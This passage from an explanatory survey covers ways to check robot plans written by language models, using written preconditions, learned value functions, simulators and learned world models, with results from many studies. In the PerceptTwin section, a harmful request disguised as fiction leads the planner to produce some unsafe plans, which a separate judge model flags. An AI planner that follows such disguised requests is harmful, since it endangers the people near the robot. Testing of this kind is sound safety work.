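| 5. open the fridge | near fridge: true; hand empty: true | near fridge and mug, hand empty, fridge open |
| 6. pick up the mug | near mug: true; hand empty: true | near fridge, holding mug, fridge open |
| 7. put the mug in the fridge | holding mug: true; near fridge: true; fridge open: true | mug in fridge, hand empty, fridge open |

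The goal of having a mug in the fridge is now met, so the checker accepts the plan. Unlike SayCan, the checker finds the problem while the robot is still at the table, because it can work out from the written effects what the hand will be holding by line 4.

The planner can also use the report of a failed precondition to correct its plan. *CAPE* (Raman, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) turns such reports into sentences and adds them to the planner's prompt. In one example, a one-armed Boston Dynamics Spot robot was preparing for a run and holding a cap when the planner proposed picking up an energy drink. The program added the error "I am already holding the cap", and the planner, one of OpenAI's davinci-instruct models, wrote a step to put the cap down first. In VirtualHome, people judged 49.63% of CAPE's plans correct, compared with 28.89% of SayCan's. The share of plans that could run was similar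 for both, so the messages mainly produced plans that suited the task better.

### Who fills in the facts

The walkthrough assumed that the checker knew the hand was full. In a real room, the system has to work that out, usually from camera images. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of using a vision-language model. In one, the model looks at the image and chooses the actions itself. In the other, it only answers yes-or-no questions such as "Is the agent holding a bowl?", and a classical search program uses the answers to find a plan. Before each action, the model answers questions about the action's preconditions, and afterwards about its effects. If an answer doesn't match the rules, the system rebuilds its list of facts and plans again.

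On average across five open models, including Qwen3-VL 32B and InternVL3.5 38B, the question-answering systems solved 46% of the coloured-block stacking tasks, and the direct planners solved 9%. In a simulated household the order reversed, and question answering solved 5% of tasks while direct planning solved 34%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 showed the same reversal.

The blocks are all in view, and the stronger models were almost always right about which block lay on which. In the household environment, even the strongest models were less than 90% accurate about whether a door was open or an object was within reach. An episode there can require up to 120 answers, and one wrong answer can ruin the plan. If the errors were independent, a model that was right 99% of the time would get all 120 answers right in about 30% of such episodes.

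The direct planners' success on household tasks did not depend much on images. When Merler and colleagues gave InternVL3.5 blank images, it still solved 24% of these tasks, the same as with real images, while its success on block tasks fell from 16% to 4%. Text about the goal, the available actions and the objects out of view was evidently enough for many chores. Merler and colleagues compared whole systems, so their results don't show how the direct planners would have done with a precondition check added.

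A language model can also judge the steps. In *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025), a model first translates the task into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. For making tea, the formula requires the robot to heat water, add tea and serve it eventually, but in no particular order, so a plan that serves the tea before heating the water satisfies it. A language model then uses the neighbouring steps and the terms from the formula to decide whether to keep, move or remove each step, or add another. No part of the system tracks the state or tests preconditions by rule.

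Grigorev and colleagues compared the corrected plans with reference plans but didn't run them. With a version of Anthropic's Claude as the judge, differences in order fell from 16.48 to 9.47 per plan, but missing actions fell only from 10.28 to 10.17. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity to the reference plans was 0.183 for the full system and 0.178 without the logic. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from the language model's judgement, and the test doesn't show whether more of the plans could run.

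### Objects and rules that nobody listed

Each filter needs something in advance, and the ones that rely on written rules fail differently from the learned ones when it is incomplete.

| Filter | What it needs first | An unlisted object or rule |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded Decoding | a controller or detector that can score partial commands | the planner can still name the object, but its score may be unreliable |
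| SayCanPay | several hundred correct plans from the same environment | the networks return a score anyway |
| CWM | records of actions that worked and failed | the model returns a score anyway |
| Written preconditions | every action's rules, the objects and the starting facts | a missing fact blocks possible steps; a missing rule lets impossible ones through |
| VerifyLLM | a capable language model and example translations | the result depends on the model's general knowledge |

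PDDL checkers normally treat any unlisted fact as false. If nobody records that the hand is empty at the start, the checker rejects every pick-up action. A missing rule can have the opposite effect. The checker passes the mug-first plan if nobody writes the rule that opening a door needs a free hand, and the mistake shows up only when the robot tries to open the fridge.

Learned scorers have no such list and always produce a score, even for objects unlike any in their training data. Hazra and colleagues tested this with blocks and bowls in new colours and with more blocks than before. When Flan-T5, a Google model, planned without a filter, 94 of 100 plans succeeded. Adding the Can score cut this to 26, and adding Pay as well cut it to 18. On familiar blocks, 96 plans had succeeded with or without the filters. In the unfamiliar locked-door tasks, the Can score raised Flan-T5's successes from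 1 in 100 to 28. An unreliable filter can therefore help a planner that nearly always fails, but it can make a good planner fail much more often.

An advantage of written rules is that a program can correct them after a mistake. *PSALM-V* (Zhu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) starts with only the names of the actions and the types of object they apply to. A language model, GPT-4o, proposes preconditions and effects, and the system tries out a plan. When an action fails, the model suggests which precondition was missing, and the system revises its rules and tries again. Each proposed rule has a belief between 0 and 1, the probability that the system includes it in the next version. The belief starts at 1 and falls to 0.8 if the model doesn't propose the rule in the next round, or to 0.66 if the model proposes the opposite.

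In ALFRED, a simulated household, the system completed 74% of tasks. GPT-4o planning without rules completed 31%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 37%. When the two models wrote the rules once, without testing them, they scored 71 and 76 out of 100 for agreement with the correct rules, but none of the resulting plans succeeded. A mostly correct set of rules can be useless if it lacks a rule that matters in every task.

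This way of learning requires failed attempts, which are harmless in a simulator but may not be in a kitchen. Zhu and colleagues also tested the system on a physical arm that stacked blocks. It recovered all the rules after an average of 9.3 actions, but the arm met only two thirds of the goal conditions because its grip sometimes failed. The system revises its rules only when an action fails or the robot misses the goal. If the goal mentions only the mug, leaving the fridge open causes neither kind of failure, so the system does not learn that the robot should close the door.

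## How is a plan checked when one step limits the next?

The written rules in the mug example record whether the robot's hand holds the mug, but not where its fingers are, which often decides whether the next step can work. In Agia's example, a robot arm has to fetch a block that is out of reach and can use an L-shaped hook to pull it closer. Whether the hook reaches the block depends on how the robot grips it. If the gripper closes near the bend, for instance, the handle adds little to the arm's length. A checker that tests only whether the robot is holding the hook would accept both good and bad grips.

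Task and motion planning handles such cases by looking for grips, positions and arm paths that work together, as with the pot and the kettle. Since 2023, researchers have combined that search with language models, which propose the actions.

### The most reliable grasp can be the wrong one

In this invented example, the robot can hold the hook in two ways.

| Grip | Grasp succeeds | Pull succeeds after this grasp | Both succeed |
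|---|---|---|---|
| A, near the bend | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| B, at the end of the handle | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

A score for the next skill alone, like SayCan's, is higher for grip A. With that grip, the robot would fail to pull the block four times out of five. It could put the hook down and start again, but a controller that learned only to pick things up would choose grip A again. Grip B is better for the two steps together, although the grasp itself fails more often.

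The last column is the product of the two before it. It gives the chance that both steps succeed, as long as the pull's figure is for a pull from the state the grasp produced. Agia uses two ten-step plans to explain why adding the figures would not work. In one plan, nine steps are certain to succeed and one is certain to fail. In the other, every step has a 90% chance of success. Both sums are 9, but the first plan always fails, while the second succeeds about 35% of the time. The product also falls as a plan gets longer, so seven steps with a 95% chance each give only 70%.

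### Predicting the state after each step

*Text2Motion* (Lin, Agia and colleagues, 2023) applied this product to plans from a language model. The robot arm had four skills: picking up an object, placing it, and pulling or pushing another object with a tool. A few numbers, called parameters, determine the whole motion of each skill. For picking up, they give the gripper's position and angle relative to the object. For pulling, they give the starting point, direction and distance.

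A skill in SayCan consists of many small movements, so its value function has to discount later rewards. In Text2Motion, the program chooses the numbers for a skill once, so the value Q(s, a) is the estimated chance that the skill succeeds from state s with the numbers a. Lin and colleagues simulated a million attempts per skill and trained the value functions on 800,000 of them. An attempt counted as a failure if it involved a collision with another object. When the numbers were chosen at random, only about 3% of pulls and pushes succeeded, so they raised the share of successes in the data.

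They then used the successful attempts to train a second network for each skill, which predicts where every object will be afterwards. Together these networks form a learned world model. The score of a plan with H skills is

score = Q₁(s₁, a₁) × Q₂(s₂, a₂) × … × Q_H(s_H, a_H), where sᵢ₊₁ = Tᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The rollout predicts what happens if every step works, and the values account for the chance that a step fails. On simulated attempts kept out of the training data, the predictions were accurate to within millimetres. The states were lists of the objects' positions and sizes, which are much easier to predict than camera images.

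### Searching for numbers that fit together

Suppose the plan is to pick up the hook, pull the box closer, put down the hook, pick up the box and place it on a rack. The program has to find numbers for all five skills that give a high score. It uses the cross-entropy method, which samples many guesses and moves towards the best ones:

1. Draw 10,000 complete sets of numbers, starting near the values that each skill's own controller would choose.
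2. For each set, predict the state after every skill and multiply the five values.
3. Keep the ten sets with the highest products and centre the next round of guesses on them.
4. Do this for ten rounds in total.

That makes 100,000 rollouts for one list of skills. In the invented example, the early guesses would be near grip A, because the picking controller tends to choose it. Guesses nearer to grip B would get higher products because of the pull, and the centre would move towards B. The search therefore scores and repairs a plan, and the language model doesn't have to choose the grip. According to Agia, planning with learned predictions was up to 10,000 times faster than methods that used a simulator to predict the future.

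A value function can also return a high value for a step unlike any in its training, such as placing a dish that isn't in the hand. To catch this, Lin and colleagues trained eight value functions per skill and rejected a step if the eight values differed too much. Agia and colleagues tested a similar safeguard with a classical planner in place of the language model. In a packing task, some blocks were tipped over or behind the robot, positions that the skills' training had not included. Discarding the plans with the most uncertain values raised the success rate substantially. In a hook task without such unfamiliar positions, the method succeeded 97% of the time without the safeguard and slightly less often with it.

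### Complete plans first, single steps as a fallback

Text2Motion's language model first translates the instruction into relations that must hold at the end. For "Get two boxes onto the rack", it lists alternatives, such as having the red and blue boxes on the rack, or the yellow and cyan ones. The program compares the predicted states with this list. Without this check, a plan that moves only one of two dishes to the sink could score well, since moving one dish is easier than moving both.

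The model then writes five complete plans. The program optimises the numbers for each, drops the plans that don't reach the goal in the rollout, and returns the one with the highest product. If no plan is left, the program adds a single step. The language model proposes five possible next skills, and the program appends each one to the steps so far and optimises the numbers for the whole sequence again. It multiplies the language model's score for each skill by the skill's estimated chance of success, and keeps the skill with the largest result. The arm doesn't move until planning is finished, so the model writes five new complete plans for the rest of the task from the predicted new state.

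SayCan multiplies the same two factors, but only for the robot's current state. Text2Motion makes its estimate for a predicted later state, and it can still change the grip on the hook when it adds the pull to the plan.

### Sixty simulated runs

Lin and colleagues tested the system on six tabletop tasks with boxes, a hook and a rack, each in ten random arrangements. In one task, the robot had to move two boxes aside and then push a third under the rack with the hook. In three others, it had to put one or two boxes on the rack, and the text description of the scene left out whether the boxes were within reach. The planners were two OpenAI models from 2022, text-davinci-003 for the complete plans and code-davinci-002 for everything else.

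Text2Motion was compared with two systems, one modelled on SayCan and the other on Inner Monologue, a follow-up that also gives the language model a text description of what has happened so far. Both comparison systems used the same skills and value functions as Text2Motion, but they chose each skill only after carrying out the previous one. They could also try again after a failure, whereas Text2Motion never asked the language model for a new plan during execution.

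Text2Motion succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 13% for the one-step systems. On the two tasks whose instructions largely spelled out the steps, the one-step systems succeeded at most 20% of the time, although they completed between 50% and 80% of the subgoals. They made progress until an earlier choice blocked a later step. The version given a text description of the current state did about as well as the version without one, so in these tasks the description did not make up for the failure to look ahead.

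The gap is wide partly because Lin and colleagues chose tasks in which early choices restrict later ones. SayCan did far better in its 2022 kitchen trials, where the robot mostly found, carried and put down single objects. Checking the goal also contributed to Text2Motion's lead. When Lin and colleagues replaced that check with a score for stopping, as in SayCan, the success rate of the step-by-step search fell by about 10 percentage points.

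Lin and colleagues divided the failures of systems that produce a whole plan into planning failures, in which the program found no plan predicted to reach the goal, and execution failures, in which it accepted a plan that then missed the goal. This division doesn't apply to the one-step systems, because they never have a whole plan to accept. The table gives the results for the three tasks in which the text didn't show what was within reach.

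| Method | Found a plan | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| complete plans only | 20% of runs | 10% on the one-box task, 0% on the two-box tasks |
| step-by-step search only | over 90% of runs | 40% to 60%, depending on the task |

With the search alone, at least three in ten runs therefore failed after the check had accepted the plan, even though the program recalculated the remaining numbers after every skill. Wrong predictions, motions that failed by chance, and goals that the language model mistranslated all count as execution failures, so any of them could have contributed.

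The combined method had fewer failures of both kinds. In the two-box tasks, its successful plans averaged seven steps, about three of which came from the search. Once those steps were in place, the language model could complete the plan. This is probably because the hard part was discovering that the robot needed the hook, which the value functions could show but the text could not.

Agia's dissertation of March 2026 describes the same experiments, with the same language models and results. The 69% improvement it reports is the difference in percentage points between 13% and 82%, so the success rate was about six times that of the one-step systems. The dissertation also explains the method for scoring sequences more fully and includes tests without a language model. In those tests, skills trained separately matched or beat a system trained directly on the test tasks in six of nine cases.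 Text2Motion's skills choose their numbers once and then follow a fixed motion, but many newer controllers adjust their movements continuously from camera images. Agia describes planning sequences of these newer controllers as an open problem.

### A program with open numbers

Text2Motion needs a trained value function and a trained world model for every skill. Curtis, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the PRoC3S*, replaced both with a physics simulator and gave the language model a larger role. In their system, PRoC3S, the language model writes a short program that produces a plan with some numbers left open, and it gives a range for each open number. A second program draws values from these ranges, runs the resulting plan in the simulator and checks for violations.

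This helps with goals such as "draw a star", which are hard to express as a list of relations between objects. A star takes at least five straight lines, and each line needs four coordinates, so the plan contains at least 20 numbers. A language model can write the geometry of a star as a formula, so only a few values, such as the position and size, still have to be chosen.

The simulator tests four types of constraint:

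- The arm must be able to reach the position. A solver computes the joint angles, and the position fails if those angles put the hand somewhere else.
- The gripper must not hit anything except the object it is handling.
- The grasp must hold. Part of the object has to be between the fingers, and the object must not fall out in the simulation.
- An object must stay where the robot releases it.

The language model receives no list of these constraints. If no sample passes, the program reports the two most common violations to the model, with the skill and step at which they occurred. In one example, the robot has to put a green block into a bowl, but an orange block lies on top of the green one. Every sample fails, and the program reports that the gripper hit the orange block at the first step. The model then writes a new program that first moves the orange block out of the way, with two more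 open numbers for where to put it.

The simulator tests only whether a plan violates the constraints. The prompt tells the language model to write a program that reaches the goal whatever values are chosen for the numbers it leaves open, but no component checks that it does. A drawing of the wrong shape would therefore pass if it met the constraints, whereas Text2Motion would at least compare the predicted end state with a translated version of the goal.

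Curtis and colleagues ran each of ten simulated tasks ten times, with a GPT-4 model from January 2024 as the planner. The simulator could test up to 1,000 samples per program, or 10,000 for drawings, and the model could revise its program up to five times. The researchers judged whether the result met the goal. One comparison method was LLM³, in which the language model writes every number itself and also receives failure reports.

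| Task | PRoC3S | PRoC3S without failure reports | LLM³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| draw a star | 80% | 100% | 40% |
| draw an arrow | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| draw a letter | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| enclose two obstacles | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| stack a pyramid | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| line up five blocks | 70% | 10% | 50% |
| pack blocks together | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| free a covered block | 70% | 20% | 20% |
| pack household objects | 60% | 10% | 0% |
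| stack household objects | 70% | 40% | 0% |

The averages are 73%, 46% and 32%. With only ten runs per task, a difference of 10 or 20 points in one row means little. The comparison with LLM³ shows that a GPT-4 model of that time wrote poor coordinates even when it had a chance to correct them. A third method, in which the model wrote a program with no numbers left open and no check, averaged 22%.

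Checking a plan this way takes time. PRoC3S took about 20 seconds on average to plan a star, most of it spent waiting for the language model. Planning how to pack household objects took about 12 minutes, nearly 11 of which were spent testing samples.

On a physical arm, Curtis and colleagues ran four tasks five times each, and 14 of the 20 runs succeeded. In one of the six failures, the program found no plan in time. In the other five, the simulator had accepted the plan, but the robot lost its grip or hit something, and the arm did not try again. The simulator's copy of the table included each object's position but not an estimate of its full orientation, which may explain some of the failed grasps. The check also returns only yes or no, so a grasp that barely holds in simulation passes like a secure one, whereas a product of probabilities would favour the secure grasp.

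### What to report when a motion fails

Random sampling can miss a solution that exists. If a fraction f of possible values works, the chance that at least one of N samples works is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ. With 1,000 samples, this is 63% when one value in a thousand works and 10% when one in ten thousand does. A language model told that every sample failed may therefore abandon a sound plan that needed only a more precise placement. Curtis and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to produce a correct plan, or to find one when one exists. They also observed that the model rarely recovered after one wrong revision.

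A failure may also appear at a later step than the one that caused it. Suppose PRoC3S had a skill for pulling, and the language model wrote a program for the hook task that always set the grip position near the bend. The pull would miss the block but violate no constraint. The violation would come when the robot tried to pick up the block and could not reach it. The model would receive feedback about that step and would have to work out that the problem was where the robot had gripped the hook.

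*Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning* (2025) presents ViLaIn-TAMP, a system for a two-armed robot. A vision-language model writes a PDDL file that lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal. A classical planner uses this file to choose the actions, and motion-planning software looks for arm movements to carry them out. If either fails, the model receives a report of the failure and revises the file, and the system plans again.

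The motion software displayed the reasons for its failures in a graphical window, where a program couldn't read them, so the researchers modified the software to extract them. The report on a failed motion contains short comments from the software, a record of the step at which planning failed, and a template sentence that names the action, the arm, and the collision or the position out of reach. In one example, the two arms would collide while slicing food. The model can respond to the report only by changing the file of objects, facts and goals. If the fault lies in the rules for an action, a better report won't help unless the model is also allowed to change those rules.

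All of these reports come from computed motions, so the robot can collect many failures without touching anything. But some failures appear only when it moves. In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026), a robot that fails at an action while collecting rubbish calls a remote operator, who steers it through the difficulty and describes the result in words. The language model uses this description to update its plan. The robot got further with this help than alone, though the evidence comes from one task.

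## Can a simulation built from the robot's own map test a plan?

A simulator can test a plan for a particular kitchen only if it contains a copy of that kitchen. VirtualHome and similar test environments come with ready-made rooms, but nobody has modelled the room that a household robot enters for the first time. Robotics researchers call a simulated copy of a real place a digital twin, and building one used to take a lot of manual work. PerceptTwin, which Gauthier and colleagues presented at a robotics conference in 2026, builds the copy automatically from the robot's map of its surroundings. It then runs the planner's steps in the copy, and a second language model judges the result.

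### From a map to a simulated room

The map comes from ConceptGraphs, software that turns a robot's camera images and depth measurements into a list of separate objects. For each object, the map holds a written description, some images, and a point cloud (a set of measured points on the object's surface). PerceptTwin builds the simulated room from this information alone, in three steps.

1. It gets a 3D model of each object. One method searches a large database of models. A program called CLIP converts images and descriptions into lists of numbers, which are similar when the things they represent are similar, and PerceptTwin keeps the models closest to the real object. It discards any whose size differs too much from the point cloud. The other method generates a new model from the robot's own images.
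2. It places each model where the robot measured the object. Standard alignment methods often failed because the measurements were noisy and the models inexact. Gauthier and colleagues got better results by keeping every model level and its proportions fixed. The program also works out relations, such as a mug being on a table, from the boxes that enclose the point clouds.
3. A language model chooses which of the robot's skills apply to each object. It receives the object's description and facts about the robot, such as its height and number of arms. It might mark an onion as something the robot can slice, and a knife as something to slice with.

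For a scene of about 30 objects, the database method took about 5 minutes on an ordinary workstation, while generating the models took about an hour and needed a powerful graphics processor. The database sometimes returned a poor match, such as a pickup truck in place of a van. This matters less for the planner, which works from text, than for a person watching the simulation.

*Perception-Driven Digital Twin Generation for Simulation-Ready Robotic Environments* (Rügemer and Leins, 2026) describes a similar conversion for robots in household competitions and lists feasibility checks among its uses.

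### Error messages and a judge

PerceptTwin runs the plan one skill at a time. If a written precondition is false, the run stops and the planner gets a fixed error message.

If a plan runs to the end, the judge reads the user's request and the list of changes. After the robot picks up a mug, for instance, the list shows that the robot is now holding it, that the distance between them has fallen from 0.75 to 0.25 metres, and that the mug is no longer on the table. The judge labels the plan "correct", "incorrect" or "unsafe" and gives a reason. The planner can use this feedback to revise the plan, and the cycle can repeat up to five times.

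In a task to prepare vegetables, the judge marked one plan as unsafe because the knife was about 0.75 metres from a person. No precondition covered this. The judge found the problem by combining a distance from the simulated room with general knowledge about knives.

The judge receives the user's request, including any false claims in it, but not the planner's text, which makes it harder for a faulty planner to mislead the judge. When Gauthier and colleagues told the system that the knife was made of foam, the judge still rejected its use near a person. When they disguised a harmful request as fiction, the planner still produced some unsafe plans after feedback, and the judge flagged them.

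### What the feedback achieved

Gauthier and colleagues tested three OpenAI models from August 2025 as planners, with GPT-5 as the judge throughout. Two tasks involved stacking blocks in a given order. The other three were preparing vegetables, putting a pepper in a cooler, and preparing vegetables and then putting them in the cooler. Each model attempted each task five times with different random seeds, for 25 runs per model. The table leaves out the harmful request, for which no plan should succeed.

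| Planner | Success before feedback | Success after feedback | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24% (6 runs) | 88% (22 runs) | 64 points |
| GPT-5 Mini | 8% (2 runs) | 48% (12 runs) | 40 points |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0% | 12% (3 runs) | 12 points |

The "≈39%" average improvement that Gauthier and colleagues report is the mean of three gains in percentage points. On the longest task, which needed at least 17 steps, GPT-5 went from no successes to four out of five.

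All three planners received the same kind of feedback, but their gains differed greatly. GPT-5 turned most of its failed plans into successes, while GPT-5 Nano could rarely use the feedback. Rejecting a bad plan that the planner can't repair still has some value, because the robot can stop and ask for help, but the task remains unfinished.

A plan counted as a success if it reached the goal in the simulated room. Gauthier and colleagues report no runs on a physical robot, so the 88% does not measure execution success. The same simulation supplied the feedback and the final score, so any mistake carried over from the map would affect both.

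### Physics, written rules or the judge?

The experiment compares plans before and after feedback from the whole PerceptTwin system. Gauthier and colleagues used a simple planner, just a language model with a prompt, so that the improvement would come from PerceptTwin and not from other planning software. They didn't test PerceptTwin's parts separately, but the errors they describe give some indication of what each part contributed.

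| Error in the plan | Part that reported it | Information it needed |
|---|---|---|
| slicing without holding the knife | written precondition | what the hand holds |
| leaving the pepper on top of the cooler | judge | where the pepper ended up |
| using a knife close to a person | judge | the distance between them |

A line-by-line checker could find the slicing error from text alone. The distance to the person comes from object positions, which the robot's map already contains. A program that tracked these positions as the plan ran might have given the judge much of the same information. None of the three errors clearly required calculating forces, friction or balance.

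PerceptTwin simulates the movement of the robot and the objects it carries, but its written preconditions for picking something up don't cover whether the object is too slippery to hold. Slicing changes only an object's text record. An onion marked "sliced" stays whole in the simulation, so the simulation can't show a piece rolling off the counter or the slices failing to fit in a container.

To separate the contributions, researchers would need to run the same planners with only the precondition messages, with a judge that had no simulation, and with five more attempts but no explanation of what was wrong. Some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

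The judge also made mistakes. In one of the block tasks, it twice marked a plan as incorrect because it assumed the tower belonged in a cardboard box, which nobody had asked for. It made no such mistake in the other block task. On the harmful request, it used "unsafe" and "incorrect" interchangeably. Gauthier and colleagues checked all of the judge's final answers by hand and found the rest accurate, but five ordinary tasks are too few to show how often the judge would miss a danger in a real home. The judge was also the same model as the best planner, so it may miss the same errors.

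### Does watching the simulation help people?

A person could also watch the simulated plan before approving it. Gauthier and colleagues asked 93 people to predict whether plans would succeed. Everyone saw a picture of the scene and either a video of the robot's point cloud or a video of the plan running in PerceptTwin. Some plans stopped partway because a step was impossible, while others ran to the end and participants had to judge whether the result was right.

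Accuracy rose for both kinds of plan, but only the gain for plans that stopped partway was statistically significant. That improvement is not surprising, because the simulation can display an error message when a plan stops. The gain is up to 18% in the paper but up to 8% in the summary on the Gauthier and colleagues project page. The study doesn't establish that watching a simulation helps people notice when a plan runs smoothly but ends in the wrong state, which is harder to spot because no error message appears.

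### Testing pushes, bowls and dough

Other systems depend more on physics. *SIMPACT* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) built a simulation from a single image with depth measurements. Its planner, Google's vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, also estimated properties such as mass and friction. The model proposed ten action sequences, then wrote up to three improved versions based on the simulated results. After simulating each new version, it judged whether the task was done, and the robot carried out the sequence it accepted.

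One task was to push a carton forward without knocking it over. In the simulation, a push near the top toppled the carton, so the planner chose a lower point. A written list of preconditions would not normally include the height at which a push would topple a carton.

Liu and colleagues also tested two reduced versions. One simulated the first ten sequences and picked the best, and the other had no simulation, so the planner had to judge its own proposals. Each version attempted each task ten times on a physical arm.

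| Task | Full system | Best of the first ten | No simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| push a carton | 80% | 30% | 20% |
| stack two bowls | 60% | 50% | 0% |
| lean a box upright | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| bend a rope into a U | 90% | 40% | 30% |
| squeeze dough into a square | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| push a bottle around a box | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| sweep up coffee beans | 70% | 70% | 20% |

The averages are 71%, 46% and 14%. This is much stronger evidence for the value of simulated physics than PerceptTwin provides, because the same model planned with and without simulated physics, and the robot then attempted the task. However, Liu and colleagues chose tasks in which small differences in contact matter, so the benefit could be much smaller for fetching a mug.

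They also compared simulated and real outcomes in 100 runs, half of them with plans that had not been improved. The outcomes matched in 89 runs. In the other 11, the plan worked in simulation and failed in reality. At least 35 real attempts succeeded, so at most about a quarter of the plans that worked in simulation failed on the robot. The 89% match rate isn't the chance that an accepted plan will work, because it includes plans that failed in both. No plan that failed in simulation succeeded on the robot, so in this sample the check would not have blocked a good plan.

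Building the simulation took about two minutes on average. Proposing, simulating and improving the actions took another four and a half minutes, most of it spent waiting for the language model. This is short enough for a single careful task, but a robot that did it before every push would be very slow.

### Knocking a ball off the desk

Whether opening a microwave is harmless depends on what is in front of the door. *Embodied Tree of Thoughts* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a task in which the door would push a tennis ball off the desk. The robot can open the door, so no precondition fails, but it can't retrieve the ball after it falls.

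The planner, GPT-4o, writes several possible plans, and the program arranges them in a tree where plans with the same first steps share a branch. The program runs each action in a simulated copy of the table, and GPT-4o compares the objects before and after. It marks an action as unsafe if the action causes a change that the robot can't easily undo. This definition covers the lost ball, but not harm that leaves every object in place. When an action fails or is unsafe, GPT-4o revises the plan, for example by moving the ball first.

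Xu and colleagues ran eight tasks ten times each on a physical arm, and counted a run as successful only if it reached the goal without harmful changes. The full system succeeded in 88.8% of runs. A version that simulated the plans but could not revise them succeeded in 35%. This version did well on three tasks, where one of the original plans worked, but failed every run of the other five because the planner had not proposed a good plan.

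The simulation was not always needed to foresee a problem, and it helped most where the outcome was hard to guess from a picture. Another planner based on GPT-4o, prompted to reason step by step about possible failures, succeeded with the microwave in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 9 for the full system. When the robot had to put a pen into a holder that had an apple on top, that planner succeeded in 1 run, compared with 8 for the full system.

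Nine of the full system's 80 runs failed. Four failures came from the robot's movements and four from bad depth measurements. Only one came from a wrong prediction. In the simulation, the pen came to rest against the gripper, but the real holder would have tipped over.

An earlier system, *Prompting with the Future* (2025), also gives a vision-language model pictures of simulated outcomes, but uses them to choose the robot's next small movement. Xu and colleagues point out that it sticks to one way of dividing the task into steps, so it can't recover if that division is wrong.

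### How good does the copy have to be?

Xu and colleagues did not make their copies fully automatically. A person sometimes had to mark objects in a stack, correct their sizes or adjust their positions, and a drawer needed a second picture showing it in a different position. The simulator also normally replaced each object with a solid shape without hollows. This sealed the opening of the pen holder, so the simulated robot could not have put a pen in it. Xu and colleagues had to split such objects into smaller solid pieces before importing them. Otherwise, a check could reject a good plan to put a spoon in a mug.

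Simulated grasps need similar care. In *Any2Act* (2026), GPT-6 Astra plans in a scene rebuilt from one camera image. The simulated gripper holds an object only after both fingers have touched it from opposite sides for 30 milliseconds, so it can't lift an object it never reached. The system uses these runs to produce robot training examples, not to approve plans, but the same rule would make a plan check stricter.

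A simulation can also reveal mistakes in the written rules. The PSALM-V system corrects a language model's rules only after an action fails or the robot misses the goal. *LODGE* (Kienle, Alt and colleagues, 2025) also compares the written effects of a successful action with what changed in a simulator. If the rule for picking something up mentions only the grasp, but the simulation shows that a drawer also opened, the model corrects the rule. This works only for facts the simulator can test, so if the model invents a new kind of fact, such as whether something is clean, the simulation can't check it. PerceptTwin's preconditions, by contrast, stay as its designers wrote them.

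*WorldMirror* (2026) builds a simulated scene from a video of a robot at work and the robot's recorded movements, and requires that those movements run in the simulation without being replanned. A robot that has already worked in a kitchen could test its simulated copy of it this way before relying on it, but a robot planning its first task there has no recording to use.

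## Can a learned world model replace the simulator?

A simulator needs the shape, position and some physical properties of every object involved before it can test a plan. A learned world model instead needs recordings called transitions, each containing a camera image, an action, and a second image taken after the action. A neural network trained on many transitions learns to predict the second image from the first image and the action, so nobody has to write down how heavy a carton is or how far a drawer slides.

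Text2Motion's learned world model only had to predict short lists of object positions. A 512 × 512 pixel colour image contains nearly 800,000 numbers, and when a world model predicts images in a rollout, any error in the first image becomes part of the input for the second.

### Predicting images or predicting features

One option is to predict the next image. An image diffusion model turns random noise into a picture through many small corrections, and engineers can train it to do this using the current camera image and a description of the action. A person or a vision-language model can then look at the result. But the model has to produce every detail of the picture, including the table's wood grain, and it can invent events. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried a video generator of this kind in *DINO-WM*. Its images looked realistic but sometimes changed drastically within a single time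 step.

Zhou and colleagues' own model predicts features, lists of numbers that summarise what an image shows. The features come from DINOv2, a network already trained on a very large collection of photographs. It divides an image into small patches and produces one list per patch. They left DINOv2 unchanged and trained a second network to predict the features that would follow an action.

DINO-WM uses no language model. A person supplies a picture of the goal, and the program searches for the actions that minimise

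cost = ‖ẑ_T − z_goal‖²

where ẑ_T stands for the predicted features after the last action and z_goal for the features of the goal picture. The search uses the cross-entropy method, as in Text2Motion. In a simulated task that required pushing a T-shaped block into position, DINO-WM succeeded in 90% of 50 trials. DreamerV3, an earlier world model that learns its own summary of images, succeeded in 30%. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the patch features with a single list for the whole image, success fell to 44%, probably because a single list loses track of where things are. The model also depended on familiar objects. In a test with shapes that it had not seen in training, it succeeded in 34% of trials.

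A goal picture is awkward for a household robot because a person who wants a tidy table has no photograph of the result. *Grounded World Model* (2026) instead predicts the future in the feature space of a model that links videos with text, so a program can compare the prediction with a written goal.

Feature prediction has its own weakness when more than one outcome is possible. DINO-WM is trained to minimise the squared difference between predicted and actual features, so if a ball could roll left or right, the prediction with the lowest expected error is the average of the two outcomes, which matches neither. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found in *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) that such predictions became blurred in complex three-dimensional scenes. Their model, RLA-WM, compresses the change between two sets of features into a short list of numbers,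 z. It generates z by flow matching, a relative of diffusion that moves random noise towards one possible answer, and then computes the new features from z.

On videos of real robots, RLA-WM's error on a standard measure of visual difference was 0.196, compared with 0.223 for DINO-WM and 0.388 for a video diffusion model. The video model's pictures were sharp but showed things that had not happened. It also needed about 300 times as much computation per prediction as RLA-WM. These figures measure how closely predictions match real outcomes, but they don't directly measure how well a verifier that relies on those predictions will judge plans.

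### Why the planner proposes and the world model only ranks

A world model does not propose actions, so a program that plans with it alone has to score hundreds or thousands of random action sequences, most of them useless. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a trained robot controller proposed candidate action sequences and the world model chose among them. Success was highest with only sixteen candidates.

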